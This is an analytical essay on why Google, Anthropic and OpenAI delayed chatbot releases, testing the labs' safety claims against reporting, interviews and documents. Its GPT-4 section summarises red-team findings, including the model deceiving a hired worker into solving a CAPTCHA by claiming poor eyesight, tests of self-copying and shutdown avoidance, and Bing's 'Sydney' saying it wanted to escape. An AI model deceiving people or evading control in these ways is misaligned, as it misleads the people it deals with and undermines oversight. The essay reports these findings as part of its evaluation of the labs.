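Google's executives gave staff a somewhat different reason in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. 9to5Google (2022) reported that employees were worried about falling behind even though Google had similar technology. At a company meeting, one employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2022), Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that a mistake would hurt Google more than OpenAI because people have to be able to trust Google's answers. Entrepreneur quoted Dean as citing "reputational risk" and saying that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup".

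Shazeer later made the same point less kindly, recalling in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023) the conclusion that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". By then Shazeer was running a start-up that competed with Google and so had a reason to describe large companies as timid. But the executive who defended the decision and the engineer who left because of it both cited reputation, so that explanation is hard to dismiss.

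Google's concern for its reputation is hard to separate from its concern for safety. Its staff had a recent example of both kinds of damage in Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to withdraw in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler. But a company worried mainly about harm to the public would have had good reason to let outside researchers look for dangers in the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, while one worried mainly about headlines would have had reason to refuse. Google refused the request to let outside researchers use the chatbot.

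Pichai has mostly attributed the delay to the quality of the product. In September 2023 he said that Google's technology had needed to mature, and that ChatGPT had shown that the public was more ready for AI, according to OnMSFT's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai’s response to Satya Nadella’s ‘we made Google dance’* (2023). When BNN Bloomberg (2024) raised complaints from current and former staff that Google had lost its lead by being too cautious, he replied that the reality was "quite different". At a conference in October 2025, which NDTV covered, he said that Google's chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT came out, but that Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway.

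Pichai gave his most specific account in the 2026 interview with Cheeky Pint. He said that the version of LaMDA he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". Google did not yet have a complete version trained with human feedback, a method in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. He also said that Google's experience with search had given it a higher bar for quality. But he conceded that the value of such a product had not been entirely obvious, and that Google may have missed a signal from AI coding tools, where progress between models was easier to see.

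That concession is perhaps the most informative thing Pichai said, because it reflects badly on him. If executives saw little to gain from a chatbot, even a modest worry about safety would have been enough to stop its release. The remark about toxicity is harder to use as evidence because Pichai did not date the version he was describing, and nobody outside Google can test it.

Cost is a weaker explanation. Dexter Thillien, an analyst, told Fortune (2023) that ChatGPT was too expensive to run and too inaccurate to threaten Google's search engine. But Thillien was assessing the threat from a competitor, not explaining why Google had held back its own model. Running costs might have kept Google from offering LaMDA to all its users, but they cannot explain why it refused a small demo of Meena, which was a fiftieth of LaMDA's size and could have been limited to a few thousand people.

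Advertising is more plausible as a motive. Google earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to look at those results. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared public demos might hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising. Yet this motive would mainly have given Google a reason to keep the chatbot out of Search. It does little to explain why Google denied access to a few researchers, since giving them access would not have reduced clicks on advertisements. Google still drew a distinction between the chatbot and Search in March 2023. *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the head of Bard told employees that month that it was "not search".

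Publicity was a common suspicion about GPT-2, but it is an unlikely motive for holding back Meena. Google announced that decision in a single sentence near the end of a technical post, and got no headlines about a machine too dangerous to release.

### What the launch of Bard implies

Bard was not a finished product. It made a factual error in its first public demonstration, and employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched", according to Business Insider's *Two Google engineers built a ChatGPT-like AI chatbot years ago* (2023). John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it was not "really ready for a product yet". Google told the Journal that it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it was not perfect. After the launch, Pichai stressed the technology's flaws on television, as Fordyce and Murray (2023) reported in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive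 to highlight Bard’s flaws*.

The speed of Bard's launch is the best evidence that safety had never been the main obstacle. If false and offensive replies had kept LaMDA inside the company, Google should have had to fix them before launching Bard, and ten weeks is very little time to solve problems that had defeated its researchers for three years. The competition had certainly changed in those weeks. On this reading, executives used "safety" to describe a general reluctance to risk a very profitable business on an unproven product, and that reluctance ended when staying out became the greater risk.

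Some evidence suggests that Google's caution was real. Google cited safety and bias when it withheld Meena in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, so it cannot have invented the reason to excuse falling behind. The engineers who opposed the decision confirm that executives gave the same reason in private.

A company that sincerely held back a model because it expected the harm of releasing it to exceed the benefit might also have changed its mind when Google did. ChatGPT raised the benefit of a release, because Google now stood to lose users by waiting. It also reduced the harm Google could prevent by waiting, since people could already get a chatbot that made things up from OpenAI. And it showed that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, which lowered the risk to Google's reputation. Google also said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, so the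 model it finally released was probably better than the one it had held back.

The quick launch is therefore weaker evidence of Google's motive than it first appears. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sincerely cautious company in Google's position had an 80% chance of launching this quickly, and a company using safety as an excuse had a 95% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, which lowers an observer's confidence in Google's sincerity from 50% to about 46%. The launch counts heavily only against the stronger claim that Google had a fixed safety standard and would have kept to it whatever its rivals did.

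The simplest explanation for both the refusals and the launch is that executives feared what a misbehaving chatbot would do to Google, partly but not only because it might harm users. That fear could stop a demo in 2020, when few of Google's leaders expected much from a chatbot, but not the launch of Bard in 2023.

### What the delay cost and prevented

Google lost the lead in a technology that its own researchers had largely invented because it waited. It also lost the two engineers, De Freitas and Shazeer, who left in late 2021 even though Pichai had personally asked them to stay, without promising them a release. Such losses show how much a company cares about safety only if it expected them when it decided to wait. Google's leaders do not seem to have foreseen ChatGPT's success, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of how strongly they felt about safety in 2020 or 2021.

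The benefit to the public is even harder to estimate. ChatGPT launched almost three years after Meena was announced, but Meena was a far weaker program, so releasing it early would not have given the public ChatGPT in 2020. Google also could not withhold what its engineers knew. De Freitas and Shazeer founded Character.AI, which in 2022 opened a service where people talk to chatbots playing invented or famous characters. Shazeer told Wang that the technology was ready for rapid growth now, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems", and that making things up was an advantage in entertainment.

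Character.AI has since settled several lawsuits over teenagers' suicides that the plaintiffs linked to its chatbots, according to Harrison Dupré. The settlements do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths, and a Google product might have worked differently from a service built around artificial companions. Still, the lawsuits suggest that Google's executives had reason to worry about giving the public a chatbot that talks like a person. They also suggest that refusing to release one had a limited effect, because it led two of Google's most capable engineers to leave for a start-up that was willing to move faster.

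## Anthropic's claim that it had Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic says that it trained the first Claude months before ChatGPT appeared and chose to keep it private. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Unlike Google, which released its chatbot in response to ChatGPT's success, Anthropic had no search business to protect, which rules out one commercial motive for holding Claude back. But *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026), an article in the Indian magazine Open, points out that the company had only about 50 people in the summer of 2022. It may have been too small to launch Claude.

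### What Anthropic has said, and when

Anthropic made the claim in its *Core views* on 8 March 2023, 14 weeks after ChatGPT's launch and six days before it introduced Claude as a product. A 2024 TIME profile of the company gave a longer version. Amodei repeated it in February 2026 on a podcast hosted by the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, which NDTV covered.

| Date | Source | When Anthropic trained the model | Reason for holding it back |
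|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic | Spring 2022 | Safety research came before public deployment |
| 2024 | TIME | Summer 2022 | More safety testing |
| February 2026 | Amodei | 2022, before ChatGPT | A release might start an arms race and leave too little time to build safe systems |

The dates are close enough to be consistent. Developers train a chatbot in stages, first on general text and then on conversations, so "spring" and "summer" may refer to different stages of the same work. A Reuters report of June 2026 says "early 2022", but it cites Anthropic as its source for the story, so the phrase is probably a loose paraphrase.

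The three reasons given for holding Claude back predict different launch times, though a company could have had all three. If Anthropic had too few people to do research and run a product, it should have launched when it could hire more. If it was waiting for test results, it should have launched when Claude passed, regardless of what OpenAI was doing. If it feared starting a race, it should have been willing to launch once another company had started one. Outside partners were testing Claude within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. That timing best fits the fear of starting a race. It fits the wait for test results only if the tests happened to finish around the same time.

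The racing explanation predates Amodei's 2026 account. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had begun deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had become smaller. This would be an odd reason unless the company had thought that an earlier release would push the public state of the art forward. Amodei has since made this concern central to his account and estimated what Anthropic lost by waiting.

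A statement from before 30 November 2022 would be stronger evidence than any of these, because Anthropic could not yet have known how much a chatbot would do for OpenAI. The closest thing to one is a March 2022 interview with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. They said the company should not race ahead, build models far bigger than other organisations' or stir up excitement about them. They were describing a general attitude rather than a decision about Claude, but Amodei cited the same attitude four years later.

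A company can be liable for falsehoods in a prospectus, so statements to investors are another place to look. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, mentions a commitment to safety on its first page, but that phrase is too general to be proved false. The passages that Sharma (2026) discusses in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* are about the future, when safety assessments "may" lead the company to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model. Singh writes that the founders have told investors there is one decision they would make again, and the context suggests they mean holding back Claude. If the prospectus describes that decision, with a date and a reason, Anthropic has taken a legal risk that it did not take by telling the story on a podcast.

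### Evidence that the model existed and worked

Anthropic's research papers confirm that it had a working assistant by the spring of 2022. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, from December 2021, Askell and colleagues put a long series of invented conversations before each question they gave a language model with 52 billion parameters. The assistant in these conversations was helpful, honest and harmless, and the model continued the pattern.

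Bai and colleagues went further in April 2022 with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Paid workers talked to the assistant and chose the better of two replies. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices, then trained the assistant to write replies that the second model scored highly. They repeated the process about once a week with new conversations. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the same general method.

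Both papers were public long before anyone had a reason to argue about who was first. They show that Anthropic had an assistant of the right kind at about the right time, but neither uses the name Claude, so they don't prove that it was the model Amodei has in mind. They also confirm part of the stated reason. In August 2022 Anthropic released a collection of nearly 39,000 attempts by paid workers to provoke its assistants into harmful replies, so it was using such models for safety research that year. Those workers, who were not on Anthropic's staff, are also potential witnesses because they talked to its assistants before ChatGPT existed.

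The evidence about Claude's quality comes from later. Singh reports that the workspace company Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo had been testing Claude for months when Anthropic introduced it in March 2023. Riley Goodside and Spencer Papay of the data company Scale AI compared it with ChatGPT in January 2023. They called Claude a serious competitor and found it better at refusing improper requests, about equal at calculation and logic puzzles, and worse at writing code.

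That is good evidence that Claude was roughly as good as ChatGPT in January 2023, but weaker evidence about the previous summer, because Anthropic had about half a year to improve the model in between. Claude might have been fairly rough in June 2022, and nobody outside the company has published a comparison from that time.

### The rumour that hurried ChatGPT

The most independent evidence comes from people at OpenAI, and it is awkward for Anthropic. Four people familiar with the events told Reuters, in a report carried by Inside Retail, that some OpenAI staff were working on a "super-assistant" in 2022 while John Schulman, a co-founder, was separately building a chat interface. They said officials considered launching an assistant in March 2023, alongside the company's next large model. Then, in mid-November, OpenAI heard a rumour that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told staff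 to get one ready as fast as possible, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

Karen Hao tells much the same story in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, and had reported a version of it in The Atlantic in November 2023. She adds that Anthropic had no imminent plan to release anything. The two accounts may not be independent, because unnamed people who talked to Hao may also have talked to Reuters. Still, the story does not flatter OpenAI, whose staff had no motive to make Anthropic look good.

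The rumour confirms that Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT and that word of it had reached a competitor. It is much weaker evidence of why Anthropic was not selling the chatbot, because one that was unfinished or too expensive to run would have led to the same rumour.

It also complicates Amodei's estimate of the benefit. He told Kamath that by waiting "probably the world gained a few months". Whether that is right depends on the comparison. Suppose Anthropic would have launched Claude at the start of September 2022 and this would have set off the same race. ChatGPT launched on 30 November, so waiting gained three months. Suppose instead that Anthropic had never built a chatbot, or had kept it entirely secret, and that OpenAI had kept to its idea of a launch in March 2023. The race would have begun about three and a half months later than it did. On these assumptions, Anthropic's decision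 not to release Claude delayed the race by slightly less time than the rumour of Claude's existence brought it forward.

Both comparisons are uncertain. OpenAI had only considered March and might have moved earlier for some other reason. A September launch by a little-known company might have attracted little attention, in which case waiting gained less than three months. But Amodei's figure is reasonable only for the first comparison, and Anthropic's principles make the second one relevant. In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that it "must make every effort" to avoid safety research that speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology. If Reuters' sources are right, its research on Claude had done roughly that a few months earlier, even without a release.

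### Could Anthropic have launched, and why did it not?

No launch plan for Claude from 2022 is public. Hao's remark that no release was imminent doesn't show whether Anthropic had decided to hold Claude back or had not yet wanted to launch it, since the company would have had no launch plan in either case.

Lack of money does not convincingly explain Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in the summer of 2022. Singh recounts that Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had led a $580 million investment in the company that April, and FTX did not collapse until November. A small staff did not necessarily prevent a release either. Character.AI, the start-up of the two engineers who had left Google, was also tiny when it opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022.

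A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out as a reason for the delay. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic in late 2022, in a deal under which Anthropic would buy computing from Google. Any shortage would therefore have eased at about the same time as ChatGPT removed the worry about starting a race, so outsiders cannot tell from the date of Claude's release which of the two explains the delay. But a shortage would have limited the number of users, not prevented a small launch with a waiting list.

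Anthropic quickly opened Claude to partners after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that Claude was already close to being a usable product. Bard's quick launch counted somewhat against Google's stated reason for holding back, but Anthropic's reason, according to Amodei, was that it did not want to go first. A company that sincerely held that view would have moved fast once OpenAI had gone first, but so would a company that had seen no market for chatbots until ChatGPT succeeded. The timing is consistent with Amodei's account but hardly favours it over the more ordinary commercial explanation.

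Singh gives the only description of a debate over the decision. In the summer of 2022, he writes, employees discussed on Slack whether to release the model. Some wanted to wait because they expected a release to make other laboratories rush out their own chatbots and spend less time testing later ones. Amodei shared enough of this fear to hold Claude back. If "some" wanted to wait, others presumably did not, and a real argument about releasing Claude would mean that Anthropic was seriously considering it.

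Singh was writing four years later and does not say who described the discussion. If it took place on Slack, however, dated messages may still exist, and they would be better evidence of motive than anything Anthropic has published. An outsider not chosen by Anthropic could largely confirm or refute the claim by reading a few of them.

Until then, outsiders can say only that Anthropic's fear of a race was probably real, because it appears in the company's statements of early 2022, early 2023 and 2026. It is less clear whether that fear decided Anthropic's choice to hold Claude back, since a 50-person research company without a product had several other reasons to wait a few more months before releasing one.

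### A costly signal that nobody could see

The best-known outside assessment is in CSET's 2023 report, which applied the theory of costly signals to AI and compared OpenAI and Anthropic in one of its case studies.

OpenAI had published a system card with its model GPT-4. CSET acknowledged that the document took time and money to produce and advertised the model's faults, but thought that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had reacted to ChatGPT by speeding up or bypassing their own safety reviews, and Google had created a fast lane for the purpose. CSET calls this multivalent signalling, in which an organisation sends several signals that may contradict each other.

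CSET judged Anthropic more favorably, arguing that by holding Claude back until another company had released something similar, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. The report concluded that this delay, which it called an installment cost, had made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

CSET's report said that Anthropic's commitment went beyond words, but its evidence that Anthropic had delayed Claude was *Core views*, which the company itself published after the delay was over. The report soundly explained what the decision would signal if Anthropic's account was true. However, it did not test that account, or whether Anthropic could have earned the revenue it had supposedly given up.

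Timing is also a problem because a signal has to be observable. While Anthropic was forgoing revenue in the summer and autumn of 2022, hardly anyone outside the company knew that it had a chatbot to sell. By the time it told the public in March 2023, it was about to start selling, so regulators and customers never had a chance to watch it forgo revenue and draw conclusions.

OpenAI is the only outsider known to have heard at the time that Anthropic had a chatbot, and it hurried to get ahead of Anthropic instead of concluding that Anthropic was holding back. Anthropic could have said publicly that it had a chatbot and would not be the first to release one. This might have reassured Altman, or it might have started the race sooner by telling everybody that such chatbots worked.

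Amodei called the choice to hold Claude back "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. In hindsight that is plausible, since ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application in history and, by Reuters' account, Anthropic spent about three years catching up. But as with Google, the relevant measure is what the company expected to lose. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a modest "research preview" and was surprised by its success. If OpenAI did not foresee this, Anthropic probably did not think in mid-2022 that it was giving up anything so large. Being first would not have guaranteed Anthropic the same results, either. Nor did the delay ruin the company. Its shares were worth about $1.76 trillion after their first day of trading in November 2026, though they have since fallen, as Nolan reports.

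### Altman's complaint about the CSET report

Helen Toner, one of the CSET report's three authors, was on OpenAI's board when the report came out in October 2023. The New York Times reported the following month that Altman had met Toner to complain that the report seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's. Toner defended it as an academic analysis. Altman then wrote to colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner and that the report was dangerous to the company, which the Federal Trade Commission was investigating at the time. He also wrote that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Senior people at OpenAI discussed whether to remove Toner.

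On 17 November the board dismissed Altman instead, but it took him back within days, and Toner left the board. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her out, and said the board had already been seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. Bret Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, replied that he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the matter.

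Both Toner and Altman had a point about the report. It was written for governments that want to judge companies' intentions, and it used Anthropic as an illustration without recommending that OpenAI copy it. But few readers would separate Toner the researcher from Toner the director, and a chief executive can reasonably object when a director publishes an unfavourable comparison with the company's main competitor. According to Reuters, the board also briefly spoke to Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership while Altman was out. Some readers may therefore suspect that Toner favoured Anthropic, but this matters little here because anyone can read the document on which CSET based its praise.

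Altman had heard about Anthropic's chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and a year later he had a strong reason to discredit the story of its delay. In the published accounts of the quarrel, he objects to the comparison and to the author's position, but he does not deny that Anthropic had a chatbot it could have released. Those accounts contain only part of what he wrote and said, so his silence on this point is only weak evidence that it did.

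### Did Anthropic promise not to lead?

Several people understood Amodei to have said that Anthropic would hold back future models to avoid a race. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, wrote in a comment he later deleted that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalls coming away from a talk with Amodei in late October 2022 with a similar understanding. In Gwern's account, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would give customers only its second-best ones and wait for someone else to raise the public standard. Critics of the company say that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive and another early investor, had the same impression, though that report is second-hand.

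The first two generations of Claude fitted this policy. Anthropic released the first after ChatGPT, and the second, released in July 2023, was weaker than GPT-4 in most respects. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed competing models. Its later models have also repeatedly advanced the frontier. People who thought Anthropic had made them a promise believed it had broken that promise without saying so.

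Some Anthropic employees have answered that the company never explicitly committed to staying behind the frontier, and that doing so was closer to a working strategy in its first years. The published record partly supports them. In *Core views*, Anthropic said that it rarely published research on AI capabilities because it did not wish to speed up their progress. But it also argued that it needed to work with the largest models. The commitment it announced for the near future, to develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards, did not rule out leading the field.

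On the other hand, an investor as sophisticated as Moskovitz is unlikely to have imagined the whole thing, and neither he nor Gwern had an obvious reason to make it up. Amodei may have described a current plan that his listeners took for a promise, made a promise and later changed his mind, or chosen words that would reassure important people without binding the company. No public notes or emails from the time show which happened.

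If Amodei had a plan and dropped it when circumstances changed, his account of the 2022 decision can be entirely true. He now calls Claude's head start a "one-time overhang", which suggests the decision was a response to one unusual moment, although he adopted this description after the dispute had begun. If he was telling people what they wanted to hear, his other reassuring statements, including the story about Claude, deserve less trust.

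Gwern's recollection is the best available evidence that Anthropic did not make up its reason for holding Claude back after the fact, though neither side of the dispute has made much of it. The conversation took place about a month before ChatGPT's launch and some two weeks before the rumour reached OpenAI. If Gwern remembers it correctly, Amodei was already describing a policy of letting others go first while the first Claude was unreleased. The recollection's weakness compared with the 2023 document is that Gwern wrote it down much later, when everyone knew how things had turned out.

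The policy also limits what the delay can prove about Anthropic's motives. A company that always lets others release first loses the advantage of leading, but it can still compete for the rest of the market and avoids the embarrassment of being first with a flawed product, so an ordinary cautious business might do the same.

Anthropic says it held Claude back in 2022 when other developers were not waiting, but it now describes its purpose differently. A spokesperson told Nolan in November 2026 that it wanted "a race to the top on safety", in which it proves that a careful company can also succeed commercially. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and making clear that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

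## GPT-4, 2022 to 2023: a safety delay and an early test in India

While Anthropic was keeping the first Claude private, OpenAI also had an unreleased model, GPT-4, which it launched on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model, training finished in August 2022 and OpenAI then "spent six months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". OpenAI backed this claim with far more evidence than Anthropic has given for its own claim. Fifteen months after the launch, a former employee said that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had tried the model on members of the public in India before the safety work was finished.

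### What the outside testers did

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, and more than 50 took part. They tried to make the model misbehave in their own fields, which included nuclear risks, chemistry, computer security, disinformation, law and health care. The system card names 41 people and notes that taking part did not mean endorsing OpenAI's plans. The names are more useful than the total because journalists can ask the testers what happened.

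Weapons experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. In some cases GPT-4 saved them several hours of research with no loss of accuracy, but many of its answers were wrong or too vague to use. Security specialists found that it could explain flaws in a short piece of code but was poor at exploiting them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested the model and found that it could not acquire money, copy itself to new servers or avoid being shut down. In one exercise, however, it got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) called the system card "unusually explicit".

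At least two testers have described the work themselves. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, said in the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. The system card reports that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The two accounts may be compatible, since suggesting a compound is not the same as designing one that works, and White had connected the model to scientific papers and other tools. Still, readers could not have inferred White's result from that sentence in the system card.

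Nathan Labenz, another named tester, recalled that the first version he used would help plan a terrorist attack without objecting, and that a later "safety" version was almost the same. He took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. Both men's accounts are unflattering to OpenAI, which makes them good evidence that outsiders examined GPT-4 before its release.

### Answers before and after

OpenAI published answers from an early version of GPT-4, which had minimal safeguards, alongside answers from the launch version. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version listed ideas and the launch version refused. When asked for a Facebook comment recruiting for al-Qaeda, the early version wrote three. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also includes an example in which the early version was more restrictive. It would not say where to find cheap cigarettes,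 while the launch version warned against smoking and then answered.

To make these changes, OpenAI first trained GPT-4 with human feedback, as it had ChatGPT. This left gaps, so OpenAI added an automatic grader, also a version of GPT-4. The grader used a written rubric to sort each answer into a category, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or harmful content. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones.

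OpenAI acknowledged that it had hand-picked the examples. It also reported that GPT-4 complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and that it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard test, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures compare GPT-4 with an older model, not with GPT-4 as it was in August 2022, so they can't show how much it improved over the six months. A closer measure of that improvement is a truthfulness test, on which OpenAI reported that its work to reduce invented facts raised accuracy to around 60%, from 30% for an earlier version. OpenAI also admitted that users could still get around the safeguards.

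### How much of the wait was for safety

The final GPT-4 could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems than the versions ARC had examined, so OpenAI's "iteration" included making the model more capable as well as working on safety. ARC never tested the final version. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on it on 10 March, four days before the launch.

The schedule also makes the delay look less dramatic. A New York Times column from early 2023, carried by Khaleej Times, cited three people with knowledge of OpenAI. They said that by November 2022 GPT-4 was nearly ready after months of testing, and that the company planned to release it in early 2023. The March launch fits that plan. OpenAI seems to have scheduled time for safety work in advance, which is sensible but different from holding back a finished product. A developer with no interest in safety would have needed some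 of those months anyway, because customers do not want a chatbot that invents facts or refuses reasonable questions, such as ones about cigarettes.

OpenAI said it delayed GPT-4 for six months partly because it feared a race between laboratories. It recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans would affect competition, and they expected that waiting another six months would slow the race. OpenAI did not wait, and it had already rushed out ChatGPT during the first delay. It deserves some credit for publishing a forecast that made its decision look worse. Still, the fear of a race had less influence on OpenAI's timing than Amodei says it had on Anthropic's.

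### Five weeks in Bing

Microsoft's customers used GPT-4 before OpenAI's did. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). In mid-March, it confirmed that people trying the new Bing had been using an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). If the delay ended when the Bing preview began, it lasted at most about six months, not seven.

During the preview, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it loved him. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI had cautioned that it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead anyway, and has since said that a safety review approved this release.

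### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and the technical report credits him and three others with the forecasting work on the race. He resigned in April 2024. That June he told the New York Times, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees, he said, believed it contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not first get approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of the two companies meant to review new models for major risks before public release. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

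Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this. He said that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, with the approval of a predecessor to the safety board. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, did not address India in her statement, but said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

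In June 2024 an outsider could reasonably have believed either side. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* played down the claim and noted Microsoft's denial. The one public trace was a complaint about "Sydney" that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, as Fortune (2023) reported. But the complaint could not show which model was behind the name. Microsoft had told Semafor in February 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", so the rude replies might have come from an older program.

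Later accounts favour Kokotajlo's version. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board of directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Business Today (2025) describes the test as the first use of GPT-4 outside OpenAI's control. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) draws on an investigation in The New Yorker and reports that one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting. It also quotes Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, as saying the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Hilton later joined Kokotajlo's campaign for more openness at AI companies, so the two men are not entirely independent witnesses.

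Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft has confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India, which reverses Shaw's denial. The report says the confirmation came after the New Yorker article of April 2026, but does not quote Microsoft. As reported, the confirmation covers the use of GPT-4 but not the missing approval, for which the evidence still comes from people who were at OpenAI.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, the director who clashed with Altman over the CSET report, later learned that it had approved only one. In *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, which covers the lawsuit between the two men, Toner says the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Neither point is about India, but both make it more plausible that a partner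 could skip the review.

### What the test contradicts

The India test does not show that OpenAI skipped the safety work. The testers still examined GPT-4, and the model OpenAI launched in March 2023 refused requests that the early version had answered.

Most readers would have taken the claim to mean that the public had no access to GPT-4 until the safety work was done, and the test does contradict that. Some people in India were unknowingly using the model in 2022 while OpenAI's experts were still looking for dangers. If the insiders are right about the approval, Microsoft also bypassed the review meant to determine when the public could have the model.

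That makes a later statement by Microsoft misleading. In October 2023, in its response to the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the joint safety board reviewed powerful models "in advance of their first release". It added that the companies had set up this process in 2021 and had used it for GPT-4. They may well have used it before the Bing launch in February 2023, but people in India already had access to the model by then. Since Microsoft dates the process to 2021, it can hardly argue that there was no process to bypass in 2022.

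The amount of danger the test created is unknown because neither company has published how many people used the model, for how long, or with what safeguards. The early version described in the system card would have helped with some alarming requests, but Microsoft may have added its own filters, and the known complaints are about rudeness.

How the test reflects on OpenAI's motives depends on who at the company knew about it. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, which would mean somebody there knew beforehand, but also that its leaders did not hear of it at the time. By March 2023 at least one director and some of the staff knew, yet the system card does not mention India, and it thanks the Bing team for "their partnership on safe deployment". The people who wrote the card may not have known. If they did, OpenAI rather than its partner was at fault for the omission.

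### Everyone who had the model

Business Standard reports that Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI to get early access to its technology. According to *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*, Jordi Ribas, who ran Microsoft's search business, said that OpenAI shared its new model in the summer of 2022. Microsoft therefore had GPT-4 throughout the safety delay.

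| Who had GPT-4 | From | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Summer 2022 | Microsoft said so in early 2023 |
| Outside testers | August 2022 or later | OpenAI's system card, March 2023 |
| Some Bing users in India | 2022, exact date unpublished | Kokotajlo, June 2024 |
| Users of the new Bing preview | February 2023 | Microsoft said so in March 2023 |
| OpenAI's customers | 14 March 2023 | OpenAI's launch |

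Whether a model was really held back depends on the conduct of everyone who has it. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4 out of its own products until the last test was finished, and Microsoft's test would still have made it available to the public. To measure a delay, outsiders should count to the first day anyone other than a tester could use the model, under any name. That day may be months before the developer's launch date, and even the developer may not know when it was.

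The companies disclosed the other dates themselves, mostly within months. The India test became widely known only because Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign its standard departure papers, which would have barred him from criticising the company. He thought this might cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, though OpenAI later said it would not take shares back from former staff. His willingness to lose the money is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his colleagues had told him the truth. He had little legal protection because whistleblower rules mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and the safety board was a voluntary arrangement.

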